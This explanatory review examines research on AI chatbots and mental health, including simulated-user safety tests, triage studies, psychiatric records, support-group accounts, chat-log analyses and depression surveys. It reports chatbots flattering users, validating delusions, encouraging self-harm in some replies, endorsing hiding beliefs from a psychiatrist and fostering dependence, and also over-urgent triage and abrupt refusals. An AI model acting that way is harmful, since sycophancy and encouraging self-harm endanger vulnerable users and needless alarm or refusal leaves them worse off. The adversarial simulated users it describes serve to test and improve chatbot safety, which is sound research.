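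The best argument for AI companions is that some people have no one else to talk to, such as a housebound woman with depression whose friends have died or moved away. If she would otherwise spend the evening in silence, an hour of conversation she enjoys may be worth having, even if she becomes attached to the chatbot. Persuading her to delete the app would achieve little unless someone also arranged for a person to visit.

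The argument is weaker for someone who still has a little human contact to lose. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations with ChatGPT slightly reduced socialising among people who already saw few others. If the woman has a neighbour who visits on Thursdays, it matters whether she keeps accepting those visits.

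## How chatbots respond to simulated vulnerable users

The companionship trials enrolled general volunteers. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether a chatbot makes someone in a manic episode worse, so researchers use language models to simulate users who are that ill and study how chatbots respond to them.

### How the test works

A test starts with a written profile of a user. It might describe a man who has slept three hours a night all week, feels brilliant, and wants approval for his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. The researchers give the profile to a language model, which writes the man's messages. The chatbot under test replies as it would to any other user, and the first model writes his next message in response. Another model, called the judge, then scores the chatbot's replies against a written guide. Clinicians score some of the same material so that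 the researchers can compare their scores with the judge's.

Testing chatbots with simulated users is cheap, and the same "patient" can talk to every chatbot. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VERA-MH* that testing one company's model costs about $220. Making the simulated users believable takes some work. In early versions of that test, they thanked the chatbot profusely and described their state of mind between asterisks. The team told the model playing them to write more like the person in the profile and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many of the simulated users then left in apparent frustration.

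### Thirty users and nine chatbots

The most detailed of these tests is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, mania, psychosis, OCD or insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of rejection and abandonment. Each user also wants the chatbot to do one of six things: agree with a belief, approve or help plan something risky, give reassurance that lets them avoid what they fear, become something they depend on, play down their symptoms, or treat their distress as admirable.

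Combining five vulnerabilities with six aims gave 30 user profiles. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The chatbots were two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, plus one Llama model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, with a median of eight, and ended early if the model simulating the user classified the chatbot as having failed.

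Two Claude models scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk. One scored each conversation as a whole, and the other scored each exchange separately. The dimensions include overall concern, therapeutic quality, mishandling of self-harm, help with risky actions, encouragement of dependence and inappropriate medical advice.

Overall concern was highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. It was also high when users wanted their condition glorified, sought a dependent relationship or asked for help with something risky, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. Some combinations of condition and request didn't fit these overall patterns. For example, chatbots mostly did well with simulated users who had OCD, but did worse when those users sought dependence or help with a risky plan.

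The type of harm also differed by condition. With depression, OCD and insecure attachment, the problems were more often dependence, avoidance and reassurance. With mania and psychosis, they tended to be more overt, such as endorsing harm to other people. A filter for dangerous content would therefore probably protect a user with mania better than one with depression who is gradually giving up their friends.

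Concern scores generally rose as conversations went on, but the pattern varied. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some became unsafe after the first turn and stayed that way, and others became unsafe but then recovered. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the rest of the conversation, so the rise can't be due to the judge scoring more harshly as the transcript grew longer.

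Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02, barely above the minimum. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Claude came out best in a test where Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, so the result may be biased. When Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge, its score worsened, rising to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5 received its score in the version run by Claude. The researchers also found that models scored their own replies more leniently than other models did. However, when GPT-5.2 rescored every conversation, its scores closely matched those of the original judge. Claude probably did perform best, but the size of its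 lead is uncertain.

### Users built to make chatbots fail

The model playing the user was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a clinically relevant failure. It could not ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, but it could keep pressing in other ways. The scores therefore do not measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford acknowledged when it announced the results.

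Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims. Those conversations scored significantly lower, so the chatbots did not fail with everyone who pushed them. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because agreeing with a healthy person's belief usually does little harm. Without a simulated user who is ill but does not try to provoke a failure, it is hard to tell how much of the concern came from the illness and how much from the pressure.

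SIM-VAIL has no human comparison either. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer argues that most people who don't know how OCD works would also offer reassurance, and asks whether we should expect more of AI. Weilnhammer and colleagues answer that we should, because chatbots are always available and people often see them as informed or authoritative. That seems right as a standard for developers. But nobody has given the same 30 profiles to friends or crisis-line volunteers, so the test can't show that a chatbot is worse than whoever the user would otherwise have talked to.

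Another reviewer objected to ending conversations early because a chatbot might have recovered later. The team continued the shortened conversations to ten turns and found almost no difference, but did not test whether chatbots recover after that.

### How far doctors agree with the scores

The first version of the paper relied on a single psychiatrist to check the judge, and the journal asked for more. The team then recruited 27 doctors online, who gave 488 ratings to 375 exchanges, each made up of one message from a simulated user and the chatbot's reply. The doctors found the simulated users convincing and called only 1% of their messages clearly artificial.

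They agreed much less about safety. When two doctors rated the same exchange, the correlation between their scores was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A doctor and the judge agreed slightly better, at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, but this is a weak standard, since a correlation of 0.41 means that one doctor's scores account for only about 17% of the variation in another's.

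The rating task may have reduced agreement. The doctors rated each exchange on a scale from "safe and appropriate" to "clearly harmful" without seeing the rest of the conversation. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist Veith Weilnhammer scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73 on a related measure), but had also helped write the users' profiles. Microsoft, which employs the study's senior author, paid for the doctors' ratings. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not tested.

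Random disagreement matters less for the main results, because each chatbot's average comes from 90 conversations. Averaging would not correct an error that the judge and the doctors share. For example, if both miss that a kind, accurate answer can reinforce a compulsion, the score for OCD will be too low however many conversations the researchers run.

Clinicians seem to agree more when they answer narrower questions. VERA-MH, which comes mainly from the mental health company Spring Health, tests only how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its 100 simulated users range from high risk to no risk. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive without validating too much, and was open about the limits of AI. A chatbot also loses marks for raising suicide when nothing suggests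 a risk.

In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians independently rated simulated conversations using the same guide. Belli and colleagues report that chance-corrected agreement between clinicians was 0.77, and that the judge agreed with them at least as well. The 0.77 is not directly comparable with SIM-VAIL's 0.41, because the statistics differ and the VERA-MH raters had practised beforehand. VERA-MH's narrower questions probably also cover fewer risks, so it could give full marks to a chatbot that handles suicidal thoughts perfectly but praises a manic user's plan to resign.

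### Recognising an emergency

Chatbots do fairly well when someone gives them all the facts at once. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 short written cases at four levels of urgency. A language model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, typically more than 500 words long. The chatbots had to classify each case as needing routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate help.

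The 15 chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and rated their confidence as high. Their answers often described the person as deteriorating badly or no longer able to keep themselves safe, but gave the lack of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. This mistake is worrying for mania because someone who hasn't slept for days and is driving at 100 miles an hour may have no wish to die.

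The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers (97.1%) were too urgent. Chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% of them right, which is worse than guessing. Clinicians also found it harder to agree on the middle levels of urgency, so some of these errors may reflect real ambiguity. Excessive caution can also do harm, since a person with panic disorder who is told that their symptoms need immediate attention may become more afraid of the next attack.

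The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. This suggests that the chatbots can rank cases by urgency reasonably well but differ in how urgent a case must be before they advise going to hospital.

The 5.5% figure applies only when the user explains everything. A man with mania might instead ask for help with a press release about his discovery and never mention his sleep. The triage study did not test whether a chatbot would notice the omission and ask about it.

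### What a long history does

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations by having a researcher talk to GPT-5 Instant as a user called Lee. Lee was depressed, withdrawn and dissociated (he felt detached from himself or the world). Over 116 turns, he came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot gave itself a name, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

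The researchers then gave this history to five other models as though each had written the chatbot's side of it. They added a new message from Lee, such as one about stopping his medication, and collected each model's reply. They repeated this with only the first 50 turns and with no history. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe ones, such as showing concern or suggesting outside help.

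| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies as the same history grew longer. Their replies often took responsibility for earlier mistakes and used the existing relationship to encourage Lee to get help. A single-message test would have missed both changes.

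GPT-4o's answer about medication shows that a reply can include the right warning and still do harm. With the full history, it advised Lee to consult his prescriber, but it also accepted his claim that mood stabilisers dulled his perception of the simulation and offered to help him record what he perceived without them. With half the history, it supported hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist and called their conversations "a sanctuary where you can explore without fear".

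*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models and for using a conversation that adapted to the chatbot's replies instead of a fixed script. The second criticism seems minor because all five models received the same saved conversation. A larger weakness is that the results come from one fictional patient and, in nearly every case, one reply to each message.

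Tests based on real conversations are less reassuring about newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 people who said that chatbots had contributed to delusions and psychological harm. The researchers took 589 excerpts from these logs, most of them about 20 messages long. After each user message in an excerpt, the model being tested received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply.

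When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional replies with a longer history, whereas the older GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with one in the study by Nicholls and colleagues. This difference may be because Lee's history was so obviously delusional that it served as a warning, while real people who express delusions also talk about ordinary things, such as recipes and problems at work. The two studies also used different models and scoring methods.

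The rates in DelusionEval are not typical of chatbot use, because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The sample of 18 people also can't represent everyone at risk. The judge made mistakes too, matching human ratings 77.9% of the time. But real people wrote the messages, so the failures can't be the result of a simulated user trying to cause them.

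Delusions can also make chatbots' suicide safeguards less reliable. Aquilina and colleagues simulated each person twice, once with distress alone and once with the same distress plus a delusion. The models detected the distress about equally often in both versions, but they directed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often when the distress was part of a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided the problem. A safeguard that works for someone with depression could therefore fail for someone whose mania has led them to believe that dying is part of a mission.

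### From the model to the app, and from the reply to the person

Most of the other tests, like SIM-VAIL, connect directly to the model instead of using the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares the two, notes that researchers almost never test the apps. An app's extra safety software could make it safer than the tests suggest, but its memory could make it less safe.

Moore and colleagues found tentative evidence for the second possibility. When they gave GPT-4o conversations that had mostly taken place with GPT-4o, 50.3% of its new replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Memory, hidden instructions or a different version of the model could explain the gap. So could the way the researchers chose the conversations, because new replies will usually look better if the originals were picked for being especially bad.

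Even an accurate score for a chatbot's reply does not measure its effect on the user. Suppose two women with bipolar disorder each tell a chatbot that they have never felt so alive, and it congratulates them. A judge would give both replies the same score, even if one woman has just come back from a good holiday and goes to bed at eleven, while the other is on her third night without sleep and stays up to write a resignation letter.

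Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that some of the highest-risk patients say the least. The paper proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour.

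Tests that measure only a chatbot's text also cannot detect whether a high-scoring reply leaves someone feeling worse. Many safety tests reward a chatbot for refusing to continue once suicide comes up. Morrin points out that ending psychotherapy abruptly is associated with worse outcomes, and that crisis-line callers often improve during the call. A refusal might therefore leave someone feeling worse, though nobody has shown that it does.

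### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are now out of date. SIM-VAIL, the triage study, DelusionEval and VERA-MH include no GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models, so their rankings are a poor guide to which chatbot is safest today.

These tests are more useful for showing whether models improve over time, though the results vary by measure. In DelusionEval, the rate of delusional behaviour was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 showed more romantic or other relational behaviour than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%). In the triage study, newer versions were not consistently better at recognising emergencies.

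System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety, are the main source on the newest models. In December 2025, before the Claude 5 models, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that clearly involved risk. The models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. These scores are so high that later models have little room to improve on them, and because the tests used single messages, they don't measure how a model responds 50 messages into a conversation.

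According to the Claude 5 cards, Anthropic found that some of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai, and said it was working on the problem in training. Companion apps that other companies build on the same models would not automatically get those instructions.

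Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is similar to its earlier models on user wellbeing. It says Claude Opus 5 is comparable to Opus 4.8, but that its answers can be longer and more detailed than is desirable when someone wants to make a dangerous activity safer. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across all of the company's standard safety tests, not just those on mental health.

OpenAI has published a more informative kind of test, which tracks how a model's responses change over a conversation. Morrin describes the company's October 2025 test, a 40-turn evaluation of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish.

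Company tests also concentrate on suicide. The mental health section of one Anthropic system card has two headings, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating. Good results on both topics would not show how a model responds to hypomania.

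## Whether chatbots cause the harm

Suppose a 24-year-old woman starts writing to ChatGPT at 2 a.m. on Monday about her plan to replace the world's banks. ChatGPT praises the plan all week, and by Friday she is in hospital with her first manic episode. Her family will probably blame ChatGPT. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot would praise such a plan, but they can't show whether the praise made her ill.

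### Symptom, worsening or trigger

López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, sees three possible explanations for cases like this.

Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and the showers don't cause the mania. The young woman may have been writing at two in the morning because she was already manic and couldn't sleep. If her delusions involve ChatGPT, that could simply be because she uses it every day. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

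A chatbot may also make an episode start earlier or become more severe in someone who would have become ill anyway. Without ChatGPT, she might have become manic in the autumn instead of March, or her mania might have been mild enough for her to stay at home.

A chatbot may also trigger an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma says this is unlikely in anyone without an underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knows for sure. This is hard to check because doctors may discover a vulnerability only after someone falls ill. One UCSF patient had no history of psychosis before she became delusional while using a chatbot heavily, but she had also gone days without sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking.

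Each explanation calls for a different response. If the woman's chatbot use was only a symptom, taking her phone away on Tuesday would not have helped, though her family could have treated the late-night messages as a warning. If ChatGPT was making her worse, losing the phone might have kept her out of hospital. And if chatbots can trigger mania in people with no diagnosis, safeguards that depend on knowing a user's diagnosis will miss some people at risk. Her chatbot use could also have been both a symptom and a cause, because mania and lost sleep worsen each other.

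### The argument in five steps

The claim that chatbots make people ill by agreeing with them depends on five premises:

1. People with these illnesses use chatbots.
2. Chatbots agree with beliefs or plans that belong to the illness.
3. This agreement changes what the person believes or does.
4. The person's illness gets worse.
5. It would not have become as bad without the chatbot.

Good evidence shows that people with mental illness use chatbots and that many chatbots agree with them, though some newer models do so much less. It also shows that some people get worse while using a chatbot. A case report can establish all three about a single patient without showing whether the chatbot's agreement had any effect.

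The evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes beliefs comes mainly from healthy people. Cheng and colleagues showed that it made volunteers more certain they were in the right, but nobody has repeated the experiment with patients. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still make this user very confident in a false belief. Because the simulation varies only the sycophancy, it can identify sycophancy as the cause. A chatbot can therefore mislead a user who is neither irrational nor ill. But a real person can also close the app or ask a friend, so the simulation can't show how often chatbots mislead people this way.

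Causation is the hardest premise to establish, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and that systematic studies were lacking. Researchers have since published several larger studies, but there is still little research on delusions and psychosis, the most serious harm. Only seven of the 119 articles in the scoping review by Diel and colleagues were mainly about either.

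For OCD and health anxiety, the second premise would be about reassurance instead of agreement. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who asks ChatGPT the same question about an ache or pain 20 times a day.

### What Danish clinicians wrote down

Østergaard's group ran one of the largest searches of psychiatric records for signs of harm from chatbots. It covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients.

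Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. Mania (counted with hypomania and mixed states), depression, anxiety, and obsessions or compulsions were each the main problem for fewer than five patients. The researchers could not give exact numbers for these groups because readers might have identified the patients. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

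The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the search, but this is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, whereas about 30% of new patients at the German clinic in Essen had consulted one about their mental health. The two groups differ, and the Danish notes start shortly before ChatGPT was released, but most chatbot use must still have gone unrecorded.

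In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that the records miss many harmful cases. They also miss harmless chatbot use, which doctors have less reason to write down, so the 38 patients out of 126 don't show that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

The definition of harm was also broad, as it included cases where a chatbot was the object of a delusion. A man who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him could have counted even if its replies had done nothing to encourage the belief. The researchers acknowledge that the notes cannot show how any of the 38 would have fared without a chatbot. Østergaard nevertheless argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as a precaution, since a doctor can advise a patient to be careful before anyone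 has proved that chatbots cause the harm.

An American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found cases less often. It searched the electronic records of one large medical organisation, where chatbot use had reportedly worsened psychosis in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. These cases were most common in patients having their first episode. The study suggests that people may be especially easy to influence early in the illness, but patients having a first episode also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more.

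### Accounts from a support group

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. From August 2025 to February 2026, it collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 of these accounts, excluding duplicates and responses with too little detail. In 95 of them, people wrote about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians read each account and recorded what it described.

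Morrin and colleagues found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts (55%). In about half of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, which they think might reflect chatbots' sycophancy. A third of all the accounts described a relationship breaking down, 17% described a job loss, and four described a death by suicide.

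These accounts do not reliably show that chatbots can trigger new illnesses. The clinicians suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of them, but often disagreed about this before a third clinician decided (chance-corrected agreement was only 0.35). The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. A previous psychiatric diagnosis was reported in 55% of the accounts people wrote about themselves, compared with 9% of those written by others. Some of the apparently new illnesses were probably old ones that the writer did not mention or did not know about.

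The form also encouraged people to see the chatbot as the cause, because it asked relatives and friends to tick "the type of harm caused". Only people who already blamed a chatbot had much reason to fill it in, so the responses would probably leave out someone who talked to ChatGPT every night during a depression and came out of it feeling better.

In the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and an expansion of ChatGPT's memory both came in April, so the timing is consistent with these changes making people ill. However, more people were using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were still fresh. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early safety signal, not evidence of cause or prevalence.

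### What real chat logs contain

Unlike these accounts, chat logs don't rely on memory, because they record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers found these people through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot's model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Another language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels themselves.

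The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. This is much better evidence that chatbots agree with people who are ill than a simulation would provide.

The frequency of agreement and flattery in the logs doesn't show that either made these people worse, partly because of how Moore and colleagues chose the logs. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. For comparison, they had no logs from people who received just as much flattery and stayed well, or from people who became delusional while talking to a blunt chatbot.

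The same difficulty applies to the study's finding that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, but people who already intend to have a long conversation may also be more likely to start a romance.

### Who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues tried to get closer to establishing cause by looking at the order of messages in logs from 19 people, recruited in much the same way. A language model had labelled every message as endorsing a delusion or not. They built a statistical model that used earlier messages to predict whether the next one would endorse a delusion.

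In the model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. There are four such effects, because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's. The model adds up what remains of the earlier effects. The table gives their strengths on the log-odds scale, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional.

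| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half is gone | Average influence during conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This suggests that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

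When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. Despite the name, it doesn't establish cause. For example, a man who is becoming paranoid might hint that his neighbour is watching him. If the chatbot spells out the suspicion and he then states it as fact, the chatbot's message predicts his, even if he would have come to believe it anyway.

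The result is still evidence against the idea that these chatbots only echoed their users, and it is the best evidence from real conversations that chatbots and users influence each other. But with 390,447 messages, even a small influence can be statistically significant. The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote or how ill they were. The Human Line Project supplied the 185 accounts and many of the logs, so these three studies do not independently confirm one another.

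### Depression across the population

Unlike the logs and accounts, surveys can compare people who use AI heavily with people who don't. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults in spring 2025 (*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, 2026). The roughly 10% who used AI every day scored about one point higher on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher. Anxiety and irritability showed a similar pattern.

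Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Confiding in a chatbot may deepen depression, but it is equally possible that depressed people confide in chatbots because they feel worse. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher for depressive symptoms than those who used it about once a day, which is slight evidence against the idea that more AI use means more depression. The researchers say their results are equally consistent with AI causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither.

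The same team then followed people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). They used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial, a method called target trial emulation. People who used AI several times a week or more were the treatment group, and everyone else was the control group. The researchers weighted the responses and compared the groups' depression scores at a later survey. The frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

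That interval excludes an average increase as large as the one-point gap in the other survey. The two studies defined frequent use differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the gap had causes other than harm from AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' conclusion that any effect across the whole population is probably modest.

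The study can't rule out serious harm to a few people. If AI raised the depression score of one frequent user in a hundred by ten points, enough to turn mild symptoms into severe ones, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.1 points. Only 16.3% of participants returned for the follow-up, and anyone who had become severely depressed may have been less likely to answer. The surveys asked about AI use in general, so the results combine people who used it to draft emails with people who talked to it about wanting to die. The surveys also ended before the GPT-4o update.

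Associations between depression and particular uses of AI can be misleading. In *Beyond Frequency*, a Chinese survey of university students, those who used AI more often were no more depressed than others. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the association was stronger for those who used it for programming. It seems unlikely that programming with AI causes more depression than using it for companionship, so different kinds of students probably choose different uses.

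The year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues has a similar problem with missing participants. People who used the app most intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were those with higher wellbeing. The links it found were also tiny. Initial use one standard deviation more intense than average was linked, through continued use, to wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

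Randomized trials can test the last premise directly. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a warm chatbot on depression or anxiety. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compared 21 days of chatbot use with word games and found no overall effect on loneliness. These results are reassuring about a few weeks of moderate use by volunteers, but they are weak evidence about the risk to someone with bipolar disorder who has gone days without sleep.

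### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI has data on far more people than any of these studies. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time.

By widely used estimates, about three in every 1,000 people worldwide have schizophrenia and about five in 1,000 have bipolar disorder. At those rates, 6.4 million ChatGPT users would have one of these illnesses. If one in 11 of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be enough to reach OpenAI's figure, even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

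That is plausible, but so is a much lower number. People with schizophrenia may use ChatGPT less than others do, and someone in a manic episode may ask only about flights and show no signs of mania in the chat. If 280,000 users would have shown signs anyway, OpenAI's estimate could mean that ChatGPT doubled the number. To find out whether ChatGPT adds cases, researchers would need to know how many similar people show such signs when they don't use a chatbot.

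The classifier's mistakes add to the uncertainty. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs, and the classifier detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07% of users, 0.04% correctly and 0.03% wrongly, so more than two-fifths of those flagged would be false alarms.

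*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis* says that its own estimate converges with OpenAI's, but the two figures measure different things.

| Source | People counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users whose chats show possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users active in one week | 0.07% |
| Danish records | Patients possibly harmed by chatbot use | Psychiatric patients over nearly three years | 0.07% |
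| US records | Patients whose psychosis reportedly worsened through chatbot use | Patients with a psychosis diagnosis | 0.013% |

OpenAI counted people who seemed ill, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. The hospital studies counted patients whose notes linked a chatbot to their symptoms, so the first two percentages match only by coincidence.

OpenAI's data would be more informative if the company published how the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania changed over time. The same post reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If those replies had been making users ill, these signs should have become less common in the following weeks. Nobody outside the company can check this because the post gives only one estimate of the share.

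### Studies that could settle the question

UCSF and Stanford University are running a joint study in which patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics can send in their chat logs. Researchers will compare the logs with the psychiatric history and treatment in each patient's medical records. They want to know, for example, whether people write more when they are manic or choose different words when they are depressed.

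For the 24-year-old woman, such a record could at least show the order of events. If her messages had tripled in number and moved to the middle of the night a week before she mentioned banks, her chatbot use would look like a symptom. If she had slept normally until ChatGPT called her plan historic, there would be stronger evidence, though still not proof, that ChatGPT contributed to the episode. Sarma mainly hopes to find markers of a crisis that companies could use in safeguards, so the study may be better at predicting episodes than explaining them. It also relies on volunteers, and it will need to include people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well for comparison.

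Researchers could test this better by recruiting people with bipolar disorder while they are well and recording their sleep, mood, medication and chatbot use every day for a year or two. They could then compare the week before each manic episode with an earlier, stable week in the same person's life. This would rule out lasting differences between people, such as family history, as an explanation, but early mania could still be the cause of any extra chatbot use. Shah and Morrin also call for long-term studies of whole populations to find out how common these harms are.

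Researchers could also use companies' updates to test whether chatbots cause harm. If a company released a less agreeable model to some users a month before others, researchers could compare how many people in each group needed urgent psychiatric care. The company would decide who got the update first, so a patient's illness could not have influenced when they received it. Linking chatbot accounts to medical records would require consent and strong privacy protection.

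Assigning patients to a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical, but researchers could take patients who already use chatbots, offer half of them a safer version or help cutting down, and let the rest continue as usual. If the first group had fewer relapses, that would be good evidence that ordinary chatbot use had been causing some relapses.

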